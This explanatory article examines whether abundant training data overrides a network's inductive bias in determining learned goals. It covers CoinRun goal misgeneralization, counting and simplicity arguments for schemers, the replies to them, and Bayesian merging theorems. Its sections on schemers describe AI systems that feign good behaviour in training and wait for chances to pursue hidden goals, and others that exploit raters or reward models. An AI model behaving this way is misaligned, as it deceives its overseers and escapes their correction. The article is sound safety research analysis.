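# Can training data override the prior? The data-swamping objection to arguments about learned goals

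## What does it mean to argue about an AI's goals from a prior?

In AI safety, a prior-based argument is an attempt to predict a trained AI system's goals from what its architecture and training method favour before it sees any data. People want such predictions because developers do not write a modern system's goals in code. They train the system until its behaviour scores well, and whatever it reliably pursues afterwards is a product of that training. Some researchers have concluded from prior-based arguments that advanced systems may well pursue goals their developers never intended. The data-swamping objection is that modern training data are so plentiful and varied that they almost completely determine what a system learns, leaving the prior very little influence. A small video game can illustrate most of the machine learning concepts needed to follow the dispute.

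### Training as a search

A neural network computes a function that turns input numbers, which might encode an image or a piece of text, into output numbers, which might encode a label, the next word or a move in a game. The function depends on the network's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and changing them generally changes the function. Training is a search through these functions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the search in terms general enough for most methods, writing $f_\theta$ for the function with parameter setting $\theta$ and $s(f_\theta, D_{train})$ for how well that function performs on the training data. In supervised learning, the data are examples with right answers, and a function scores well by matching those answers. In reinforcement learning, the function maps what an agent observes to what it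 does next, and the score depends on the reward the agent collects. The search usually uses some form of stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to all the parameters in a direction that improves the score.

Many different functions can get the same good score. For example, seven on-off switches have 2⁷ = 128 settings. A rule for whether they turn on a lamp must give "on" or "off" for each setting, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules. After a learner sees the right answer for 100 settings, 2²⁸ rules (about 268 million) still fit. For any one of the 28 remaining settings, exactly half of these rules give "on" and half give "off". A learner with no preference among them can repeat the 100 answers it saw but has no basis for predicting the other 28. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in 1980 that a learning algorithm without some bias cannot do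 better than memorisation, and the review *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) retells it.

Real datasets are much larger than 100 switch settings, but so is the space of functions that a large network can compute. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that data also fail to settle which function is learned in practical systems, in fields from medical imaging to language processing. One training procedure can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that developers set aside for testing. Those predictors can still behave very differently in deployment.

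### One coin, two goals

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for testing trained agents. A character starts at the far left of a level and dies if it touches any of the obstacles between it and a single coin. Collecting the coin is the only way to earn reward. The software can generate any number of different levels, and the coin is at the far right in every one.

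Suppose someone trains an agent on such levels until it gets the coin nearly every time. What has it learned to pursue? "Get the coin" fits its behaviour. So does "get to the right-hand end". On every training level the two goals call for the same run and the same jumps, and they earn the same reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents this way and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. (The same team also measured how far a sprinkling of displaced coins during training changes this.)

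A learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's behaviour reliably pursues, including in situations it was not trained on. The term does not imply an inner life. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well, and they do not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it. A proxy goal calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training but for different behaviour in some other situations. "Get to the right-hand end" is a proxy goal, and in this case it matches the intended goal in all of training. A distinguishing situation for two goals is one in which they call for different behaviour, such as a level with the coin halfway along.

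The change from levels with the coin at the end to levels with the coin anywhere is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in deployment. Not every distribution shift matters to the choice between goals. New background scenery might well cause the agent to make mistakes, but the same moves would still lead to both the coin and the right-hand end.

There are many more than two candidate goals. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and it took further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, gives another candidate. If coins are the only round gold things in training, then "get round gold things" also earns full reward.

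### What breaks the tie

The trained agent does something when the coin moves, even though its training data didn't cover that case. Inductive bias is whatever makes training choose one function over another that fits the data equally well. Mitchell defines it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", except consistency with the training examples. Many parts of a training set-up contribute to this bias. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia et al., 2018) lists penalties on large parameter values, the order of training tasks, and the optimisation algorithm, in addition to the architecture.

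In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a classifier trained on blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. The network could have learned to sort by colour or by shape, since both rules fit the training data perfectly. According to Hubinger, it consistently sorts by colour.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical study of an idealised theory of prediction, concludes that every learning method, including deep neural networks, must have restrictive inductive assumptions, and the lamp example shows why. Inductive bias is therefore not a defect that better engineering might remove. But a bias need not rule anything out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends thinking of "soft" inductive biases, where a model can represent a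 huge range of functions but has a mild bias towards the simpler ones among those that fit the data.

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. The learner revises these probabilities as data arrive. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes an inductive bias in Bayesian terms, as an assumption about the desired function that precedes any observation.

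Researchers can measure something like a prior for a neural network. They set its parameters at random, without training, and record which function it computes. When they repeat this many times, the frequencies amount to a prior over functions. Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work *Solomonoff induction* summarises, analyse this prior for networks that compute Boolean functions (in effect, lamp rules). It favours functions with short descriptions under each of several distributions for the random parameters.

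Hubinger cites earlier work by Mingard's group that compared the probability of reaching a particular trained network by gradient descent with the probability of drawing it at random, counting only the draws that perform well. The two probabilities were fairly close. So talk of a network's prior is more than a metaphor, but the prior only approximates what training favours, because chance also plays a part. Hubinger also takes seriously the possibility that the path of training matters, so that two runs on the same data can finish with different functions. Carlsmith notes that a strong enough bias may even lead training to settle on a model that fits the data slightly worse, much as scientists sometimes keep a simple theory that fits a little less well than a complicated one.

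Some writers use "prior" more broadly. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "implicit priors" for nearly everything that shapes a system's motives apart from selection on its behaviour. This includes the tendencies a language model picks up from human text before reinforcement learning starts. In the narrower sense, the prior is what the learner favours before it has seen any data, so it excludes these tendencies, which the model learned from data.

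### Two arguments from the prior

The best-known prior-based arguments concern systems far more capable than a CoinRun agent. These systems understand that they are in training and can plan around that fact. Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later.

Carlsmith's counting argument compares the motives that could lie behind good performance. Suppose again that the reward is for gold coins. A system might earn it because it wants coins, something that goes very closely with coins, or the reward itself. Each of these goals is fairly specific. A schemer can have almost any goal that reaches beyond the current round of training, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Whatever the goal, fetching the coin now helps the system get through training and into a position to pursue that goal later. The argument assumes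 this, and Carlsmith examines the assumption at length elsewhere in his report. So there are "more" schemers that score well than non-schemers that do, and, other things equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict version and gives more weight to a "hazy" one. There seem to be many ways to be a schemer and still score well, so without some story about why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. Belrose and Pope reject this kind of counting altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*.

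The simplicity argument claims that training favours simple functions and that unintended goals may be simpler than intended ones. In CoinRun, an agent that always heads right has no need to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies in general to be easier to learn than the real objective, because they can use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Hubinger extends the argument to schemers, measuring a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm. He divides the model into knowledge about the world, a procedure for achieving things, and an objective. Any capable system needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so the difference in length comes from the objective. A system with exactly the goals its developers intend needs an objective as complicated as those goals. A schemer can instead have a simple long-term objective, such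 as gold coins, and use its knowledge of the world to work out what the developers want whenever it needs to. The more complicated the intended goal, the bigger the schemer's advantage. Hubinger treats counting as a first pass at measuring simplicity, whereas Carlsmith separates the two, because a class with many members may be likely on a given prior even if no single member has a simple algorithm.

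### What the data leave open

Both arguments account for training. The crude version of the counting argument says that most conceivable goals are bad, so the system's goal will probably be bad. Carlsmith compares this to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. In his own version, he accepts that training selects for systems that earn high reward, and he counts only among those systems. Hubinger assumes an even stronger role for training, in which developers keep searching for situations where the system goes wrong and training on them, so eventually someone moves the coin and "get to the right-hand end" stops earning reward.

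Both arguments therefore need the training data to leave a choice between goals, and more data can narrow that choice. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes the trade-off between a rule's simplicity and its fit to the data in terms of message length. In its theory, a learner minimizes the total length of two descriptions: one of its rule and one of whatever the rule fails to predict. With little data, a crude shortcut gives the shorter total. As data accumulate, a more complex rule takes over, but only when it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In the coin example, enough evidence can therefore override even a strong preference for simple goals, but only if it distinguishes between the two goals. A level where both goals lead to the same run doesn't help, because it takes equally long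 to describe under either one.

Moving the coin distinguishes a system that wants coins from one that wants to reach the right-hand end, but not from a schemer, because a competent schemer fetches the coin wherever it is. Telling a schemer apart requires a situation in which it believes it can safely act on its own goal, and training may contain few of those, or none that it finds convincing. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motives behind identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. So the dispute over the prior comes down to how far the training data settles which goal is learned, and data that rules out an agent that runs to the right might not rule out a schemer.

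## What does the data-swamping objection claim, and who makes it?

The data-swamping objection has no standard statement. Its supporters have made it in blog posts and forum comments, usually by combining three claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The statistical claim is that with enough data, the prior has a negligible influence on what a learner learns. The convergence claim is that different networks trained on the same data behave alike. The abundance claim is that human writing contains so much about human values that a model trained on it learns them early and easily.

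### The statistical claim

Two people may start with very different hunches about how often a drawing pin lands point up, but after they watch it land ten thousand times, their estimates will hardly differ. The data-swamping objection applies the same reasoning to AI. In 2024 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate over AI risk, wrote that the data matter a lot for an AI's abilities and for its alignment (roughly, whether it pursues what people want it to), "at least compared to the prior". The commenter also guessed that data shape 80 to 90 per cent of human values, if not more, and meant the argument to hold for any kind of AI whose prior does not completely dominate its learning. But neural networks may not behave like the two people watching the pin, and Hubinger had already denied in 2019 that their inductive biases stop mattering as data accumulate.

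"Data" here includes the reward. A critic of the commenter's view gave the example of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward for winning. If the sign of the reward were reversed, the same network, with the same starting parameters, would become superhumanly good at losing. The prior is identical in the two cases, so the difference comes entirely from the reward. This supports the statistical claim that data can overwhelm the prior, but it also shows that the data can favour a goal nobody wanted.

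### The convergence claim

Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that for a sufficiently capable AI, "nurture" (the training data and procedure) matters more than "nature" (transistors, gradient descent and the network's architecture). Viteri suspects that most alignment researchers disagree, and would expect an alien intelligence even if an AI had something like a human childhood, with a loving family, peers to get along with and a wider society to join. Viteri does not expect GPT-3, a 2020 language model that uses the transformer architecture, to behave very differently from a recurrent neural network, an older design, if both predict text equally well. The engineer James Betker goes further and equates a model with its dataset.

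Viteri thinks this extends to goals because few kinds of mind work well. Accurate image classifiers, for instance, tend to develop the same internal detectors for curves. Viteri argues that the same should hold for values as for concepts, because values are built out of concepts. An AI that maximises paperclips needs a concept of a paperclip, and the pressures that make its concepts predictable should also act on which of those concepts it pursues. Viteri even expects that octopuses would have reasonably human values by the time they invented the transformer, because computer factories and worldwide supply chains require cooperation on a huge scale.

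The octopus example is about competence, though, since octopuses would have had very different data from ours. Viteri also concedes that large models trained only to predict text are "pretty alien", and worries that AI will be able to destroy people well before any pressure towards cooperation has made it nice. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, although parts of it, such as the order of the training tasks, belong to inductive bias.

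Convergence would not prove that the data had swamped the prior. If every architecture favours the simpler of two goals, every network will learn the simpler one because of this shared bias, even from data that fit both equally well.

### The abundance claim

The LessWrong commenter credits Beren Millidge with the idea that models get human values easily from data. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) expects an AI's good behaviour to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do, because judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge was disputing a common argument for pessimism. Pessimists expect abilities to carry over better, so that as an AI grows more capable it starts to pursue a distorted version of the goal it seemed to have.

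Part of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, train a "reward model" to predict the ratings, and then train the language model to give answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model is often just a small addition to a large language model, and it works well without much effort from developers. Language models can also tell ethical situations from unethical ones, and Millidge thinks they are not obviously worse at this than people.

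Other arguments are more general. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can play safe by assuming it is bad, but no such simple rule helps a system that is unsure how to achieve something. People rarely get into trouble by mistaking a bad situation for a good one, according to Millidge, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

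None of these arguments is stated in terms of a prior. The connection to priors comes from Millidge's explanation of how a language model learns to judge. He argues that people love to discuss values, so there is ample text to learn them from, and that a model learns them mostly "for free" as part of learning about the world. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which he describes as speculative, Millidge had already proposed that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which people pick up in much the same way. Even earlier, *Alignment By Default* asked whether a powerful enough learner of this kind would learn human values, but put the chance of getting aligned AI simply by continuing with deep learning at only about 10 per cent.

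Millidge's conclusion is also more limited than the title suggests. He finds it increasingly unlikely that AI systems will fail to *understand* human values, but he does not claim to know exactly how to instil them in an agent. He warns that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may produce outputs that score well without being good. The commenter is more confident, partly because developers can write synthetic training data to shape a model's values before the model has learned to deceive anyone.

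### Goals as patterns of behaviour

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject what they call goal realism, the view that an AI has a true underlying goal that explains its behaviour. On this view, a system might have a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism, the view that an AI learns many habits from its training data, which different contexts trigger, and that talk of its goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour.

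Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. A realist might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if it had a vast number of plans to choose from, Belrose and Pope expect it to pick ones that exploit the classifier's quirks, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They do not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery. So even an explicit internal objective can be a poor guide to what a system will do.

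On this view, predicting an AI's goals is easy. Gradient descent shapes the system to imitate its training data, so if people would describe the behaviour in those data as pursuing a goal, the same description will fit the system's behaviour. Belrose and Pope apply this to reinforcement learning too, which they treat as imitating the attempts that earn more reward than expected and avoiding the others.

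But training data contain many patterns, some of them contradictory. Belrose and Pope say it is a major open question which patterns gain or lose influence in situations unlike those in training. That is a large exception, because prior-based arguments mostly concern such situations. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith also doubts that reductionism captures how explicit goals work in people. Someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and an AI that plans this way would have goals in a fairly full sense.

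### The strongest version

The objection is strongest when its parts are put in order:

1. As evidence bearing on a choice between two goals accumulates, the prior's influence on that choice becomes negligible.
2. Modern training supplies data in enormous quantity and variety.
3. These data cover the situations in which the candidate goals call for different behaviour.
4. In those situations, training favours the behaviour that the intended goal calls for.
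5. If two goals never lead to different behaviour in any situation the system will meet, the difference between them has no practical meaning.

Therefore training will produce a system that has the intended goal for all practical purposes, whatever the prior favoured.

The objection depends mainly on premise 3, which concerns coverage, the extent to which training includes the situations that will arise in deployment. Premise 2 does not guarantee coverage, since even a billion varied CoinRun levels would not provide it if the coin were always at the end.

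The researcher Sam Marks describes a more realistic case in a comment on Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Suppose a model knows that its overseers have a thumbs-up button that determines its reward, and that they press it exactly when they are happy throughout fine-tuning. The data fit both valuing their happiness and valuing the button press, so which goal the model learns depends on inductive bias. Marks suspects that the two goals are about equally simple for a model that knows enough about the world.

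Premise 4 can fail on its own. Marks also worries that training will favour answers that look good to human evaluators over answers that are good, for instance by rewarding errors too subtle for them to notice. In that case the data do distinguish between the goals but favour the wrong one. A good prior would not help, and the more completely the data swamped it, the worse the result would be. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, generalises this complaint. Raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity, and an AI that had the intended values would pass up some opportunities to score better, so training would favour an AI that took them.

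### Goals that never come apart

Premise 5 is the behavioural reply to the worry about goals that fit the data equally well. Belrose and Pope develop it from a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about evolution. A frog that snaps at flies could be aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the frog lives, the dots are nearly always flies, so both aims lead to the same snaps and the same meals, and natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor took this to be a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog must have one precise aim. In their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. Likewise, they argue, an AI that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to encounter is aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in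 practice".

They also give a stricter version in a footnote, where they argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario. They add that even if a goal could change without any such change in behaviour, it would have no practical consequences. This is hard to dispute, but it gives the data-swamping objection little support, because the goals in dispute do lead to different behaviour in some possible scenario. This is true of the two CoinRun goals, and of the goals of a schemer and an honest system.

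The reply must therefore rely on the situations that a system will actually meet, and it then needs two more things to be true. One is that good behaviour in training continues in those situations, including the rare ones. Rare situations still matter because one that comes up once in a million conversations will come up about a thousand times in a billion, and a single occurrence could give the system an opportunity to do serious harm.

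The other requirement is that the system does not create the situations in which its goals make a difference. A frog cannot fill its pond with black pellets, but a capable agent might change its surroundings a great deal, and a schemer by definition is working towards a position in which it can act on its real goal. Even without scheming, an inventive agent creates options that nobody had before. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute between Millidge and the pessimists, gives the example of humans, who invented birth control and ice cream and so had to choose among things their ancestors never encountered. It traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems will work. The behavioural reply looks reasonable for a system that does familiar tasks under close supervision, but much weaker for one that spends years developing new technology without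 supervision.

### Knowing and caring

Critics of the abundance claim often accept that AI systems will understand human values. Marks agrees that imitating human value judgements should not be difficult for them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also says an AI will easily predict what people want. Its concern is that the AI will care about something else, which matches what people want during training but diverges from it when circumstances and abilities change. Birth control is again the example. Its inventors knew what led to reproduction, but they wanted other things.

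The difference affects whether mistakes get corrected. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* imagines a model with a bad habit of expecting answers to problems with logarithms to begin with the digit 2. If the model uses such an answer to design a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and a competent model will track down the error. Suppose instead that training has left the model with a slight desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no calculation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else it wants. The model's beliefs keep getting tested against facts about the world long after training stops, but its values get no similar test unless its trainers arrange one.

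The objectors answer that today's models already act on human values as well as understand them. *Alignment is proven tractable* describes a test in which a child asks a language model where to find the farm that their dog went to. The model inferred what had probably happened and told the child to ask their parents, so it worked out what an adult would want and acted on it. Viteri and the LessWrong commenter would attribute this to the training data, which shape what a model pursues as well as what it learns about values. Belrose and Pope hold that once a system reliably acts on human values, there is no further question of whether it really cares.

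Such examples count against the fear that models will follow instructions so literally that they cause disasters, as genies do in stories. They are weaker evidence about what a model cares about, because human raters reward tactful answers to ordinary questions. A model that valued being kind to the child and a model that valued high ratings would both have told the child to ask their parents. Telling these models apart would require a case where the kind answer gets the lower rating.

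## When does evidence make a prior irrelevant?

The data-swamping objection takes both its statistical claim and its metaphor from Bayesian statistics. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment "will swamp divergent prior distributions". By then mathematicians had proved several theorems to this effect, each with its own conditions. A simple example, with a coin and two hypotheses about it, shows why the theorems hold and when they don't apply.

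### Adding up the evidence

Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival hypotheses about where some observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ come from, and that each hypothesis treats the observations as independent. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a ratio for each observation: the probability of that observation if $H_1$ is true, divided by its probability if $H_2$ is true. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

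$$\log_2 \frac{P(H_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(H_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \log_2 \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_2)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior log-odds, which measures how strongly a learner favours $H_1$ after seeing the data. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, and each term in the sum is the log-likelihood ratio of one observation. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. The prior term is fixed, while the sum can keep growing as more data arrive.

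Let $H_1$ be that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and $H_2$ that it is fair. A head is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under $H_1$, which is worth 0.263 bits in its favour. A tail is only 0.8 times as probable, which is worth 0.322 bits against. If $H_1$ is true, the average toss therefore adds

$$0.6 \times 0.263 - 0.4 \times 0.322 \approx 0.029 \text{ bits.}$$

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions. If $P_1(x)$ and $P_2(x)$ are the probabilities that $H_1$ and $H_2$ give to the outcome $x$, the general formula is

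$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_2) = \sum_x P_1(x) \log_2 \frac{P_1(x)}{P_2(x)}$$

The formula weights the evidence from each outcome by how often that outcome occurs when $H_1$ is true. The result, $D$, is never negative, and it is zero only if the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability. By the law of large numbers, the average evidence per observation approaches $D$, so after $n$ observations the log-odds are roughly the prior log-odds plus $nD$.

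Now suppose someone starts out thinking the odds are a million to one against the biased coin. Twenty doublings make about a million, so overcoming this prior takes about 20 bits of evidence. At 0.029 bits per toss, it takes about 690 tosses on average to bring the odds back to even, and another 690 to make them a million to one in favour. The evidence from 690 tosses has a standard deviation of about 7.5 bits, so a particular run could easily need a couple of hundred tosses more or fewer.

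Prior odds of a trillion to one amount to only 40 bits, which take about 1,380 tosses to overcome. The number of tosses depends much more on how different the two predictions are. Against a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time yields 0.92 bits per toss and overturns the million-to-one prior in about 22 tosses. A coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time needs about 69,000. If the predictions are identical, no number of tosses is enough. The same is true if the prior probability of $H_1$ is exactly zero, because its log-odds then start at minus infinity.

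### From two hypotheses to many

The statistician Leonard Savage generalised this kind of reasoning in 1954. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, sets out the conditions. There is a finite list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The observations are independent draws from the same process, and the hypotheses give them different probabilities. Each person starts with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for each hypothesis. Then, for any threshold below 1, the probability that each person's $P(H_{true} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ exceeds it approaches 1 as $n$ grows. This happens because, as in the coin calculation, the true hypothesis gains on each rival at that rival's own Kullback-Leibler rate, and with finitely many rivals, all of them eventually fall behind.

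Everyone becomes nearly certain of the same hypothesis, so they come to agree. Savage cared about this because critics complained that statistics based on personal opinion could not be objective enough for science. He answered that objectivity is the agreement that shared evidence produces.

Many problems have a continuous range of hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin. Each exact value may then have a prior probability of zero, so the question becomes whether belief piles up *near* the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that it usually does. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full statement. Write $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, $P_\theta$ for the distribution of the data if $\theta$ is its value, and $\Pi$ for the prior. The main condition is identifiability, the property that different hypotheses predict different data:

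$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

If the data are independent draws from $P_{\theta_0}$, then for every neighbourhood $B$ of the true value $\theta_0$,

$$\Pi(B \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) \to 1 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

for all values of $\theta_0$ except a set to which the prior gives probability zero. The idea behind the proof is that an endless sample reveals how often every kind of outcome occurs. Those frequencies determine $P_\theta$, and by identifiability only one $\theta$ goes with it.

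The set of exceptions to Doob's theorem can be large. The theorem still applies to someone who is certain that a coin is fair, but it guarantees that they will reach the truth only if the coin is fair. Miller replies that this problem comes from badly chosen priors. If a model has finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions have a total volume of zero.

Data override priors less reliably in models with infinitely many parameters. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, describes a 1963 result by David Freedman. If a chance process has finitely many possible outcomes, a prior leads to the truth exactly when it gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth. With infinitely many possible outcomes, that condition is not enough. For any two hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first and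 yet, when the first is true, leads the learner to become certain of the second. So a learner can start with a prior that is open-minded in an ordinary sense and still never reach the truth, however much data it sees.

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem avoids this by requiring more of the prior. The prior must give positive weight to the hypotheses within any given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the truth, however small. There must also be statistical tests that can distinguish the truth from more distant alternatives. According to *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019), this improves on Doob's theorem because it covers every true value that meets the conditions, with no unspecified exceptions.

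### How quickly the prior fades

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem describes the shape that beliefs take on the way to the truth. It applies to smooth, identifiable models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, when the prior density is continuous and positive around the truth. With one parameter and independent observations, it can be written as

$$\left\| \, \Pi(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - N\!\left(\hat\theta_n, \frac{1}{n I(\theta_0)}\right) \right\|_{TV} \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

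Here $N$ is a bell curve, given by its mean and variance. Its centre $\hat\theta_n$ is the value that best fits the data, and $I(\theta_0)$ measures how well a single observation distinguishes between values close to the truth. The subscript $TV$ stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any one event. The bell curve does not depend on the prior, so two people with very different priors end up with nearly the same beliefs.

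QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic and an optimist watching a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. At first the sceptic puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 11 per cent and the optimist puts it at 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next one differ by just over one percentage point. The total variation distance between their overall opinions has fallen much less, from 0.99 to 0.23, so they still differ by 23 percentage points on whether the coin's bias lies above a particular value between their two estimates. How much the prior still matters therefore depends on the question. In this example, the gap between the forecasts shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tosses, but the total variation distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

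### Merging of opinions

The results so far assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dropped this assumption in 1962. Their data can be any sequence, including one where each item depends on everything before it, as words in a text do. Two people assign probabilities $P$ and $Q$ to everything that might happen over the infinite sequence.

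Their theorem needs $Q$ to be absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$. This means that for every event $A$, if $P(A) = 0$ then $Q(A) = 0$. In other words, the first person gives zero probability to nothing that has a positive probability according to the second. If so, and if both follow the usual rules of probability, then

$$\sup_{E} \, \bigl| P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \bigr| \to 0 \quad \text{with } Q\text{-probability 1.}$$

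The expression on the left is again the total variation distance, the biggest disagreement the two people still have about any event $E$. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) point out in *Merging and Testing Opinions* that $Q$ can be the process that generates the data instead of a person's opinion. In that case, the theorem means that the learner's forecasts eventually become accurate.

Absolute continuity requires more than agreement about which finite sequences are possible. One person might be certain that a coin is fair, and another that it lands heads a third of the time. Neither rules out any finite run of heads and tails, but each gives probability zero to the long-run frequency that the other expects. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and their disagreement stays as large as possible whatever they see. The first person could fix this by giving the second person's hypothesis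 a small positive probability. If the coin did land heads a third of the time, the first person's forecasts would then come to match the second's. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved a converse, described by Zaffora Blando, that opinions merge in this sense only if absolute continuity holds.

The condition depends little on how close two opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart note in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same event are compatible with it, but 0.000001 and 0 are not. They also deny that rationality requires people's initial opinions to satisfy it.

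Moreover, the merging applies to predictions about the future of the *same* data stream. Suppose someone in the next room tosses a coin and calls out the results, and every call is "heads". The coin may have two heads, or it may be an ordinary coin and the caller keeps quiet about tails. Both explanations predict that every call will be "heads", so each call supplies zero bits. If one listener favours the two-headed coin by three to one and another favours the quiet caller by three to one, a million calls will leave both sets of odds unchanged. The listeners agree completely about the next call, but they disagree about the hidden cause and about a different data stream, the tosses they would see if they walked into the room.

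Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence can even create a disagreement. For example, two people might agree that a coin is fair, while one gives an unrelated event a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 90 per cent. The coin and the event "match" if the coin lands heads and the event happens, or if the coin lands tails and the event does not happen. Both people put the chance of a match at 50 per cent. Once they see the coin land heads, one puts it at 10 per cent and the other at 90. Later evidence about the event could bring them back into agreement. Nielsen and Stewart therefore assume, in their version of the theorem, that the evidence eventually settles every question on which the two people have an opinion.

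### The conditions that the objection inherits

Anyone who uses these results to argue that data will override a prior needs three conditions:

1. **The truth has positive prior weight.** In continuous problems, the weight must lie near the truth. Without it, evidence can swamp the prior and still lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a learner considers only a fair coin and a 60 per cent coin, and the coin really lands heads 56 per cent of the time. The 60 per cent hypothesis gains about 0.006 bits per toss, so after 10,000 tosses the learner is all but certain of it, and wrong.
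2. **The data keep coming from the process of interest.** Cisewski and colleagues discuss two hypotheses about a coin that behaves fairly until some unknown toss. On one it then lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and on the other 90 per cent. Any record from before the change is equally probable either way, so a person who starts at 50-50 stays there.
3. **Rival hypotheses predict different data.** If they do not, the odds between them never move.

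The theorems also describe the limit of infinite data. With finite data, the evidence must favor the correct hypothesis by more than the prior log-odds against it, so the difference between 22 tosses and 69,000 matters.

### Are Bayesians too confident?

Belot thinks these theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesians. In his main example, a learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and has to judge whether the whole infinite sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. No finite string can settle this, since any string could continue either way. Belot therefore considers an open-minded learner. Whatever digits this learner has seen, some continuation would make it consider "periodic" at least as likely as not, and another would make it consider "periodic" less likely than not.

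An adversary can keep this learner from ever settling on an answer by showing digits that push the probability of "periodic" above a half, then digits that push it below, and so on without end. Belot proves that sequences with this effect are typical in a topological sense, meaning that the sequences without it form a "meagre" set, one built from countably many pieces that each have gaps at every scale. Yet the learner's own prior gives the entire set of failures a probability of zero. Belot criticizes Bayesians for having to be certain that they will succeed, not for failing, since every other open-minded method also fails on this problem. He argues that a reasonable person could adopt a method and still think it had some chance of failing.

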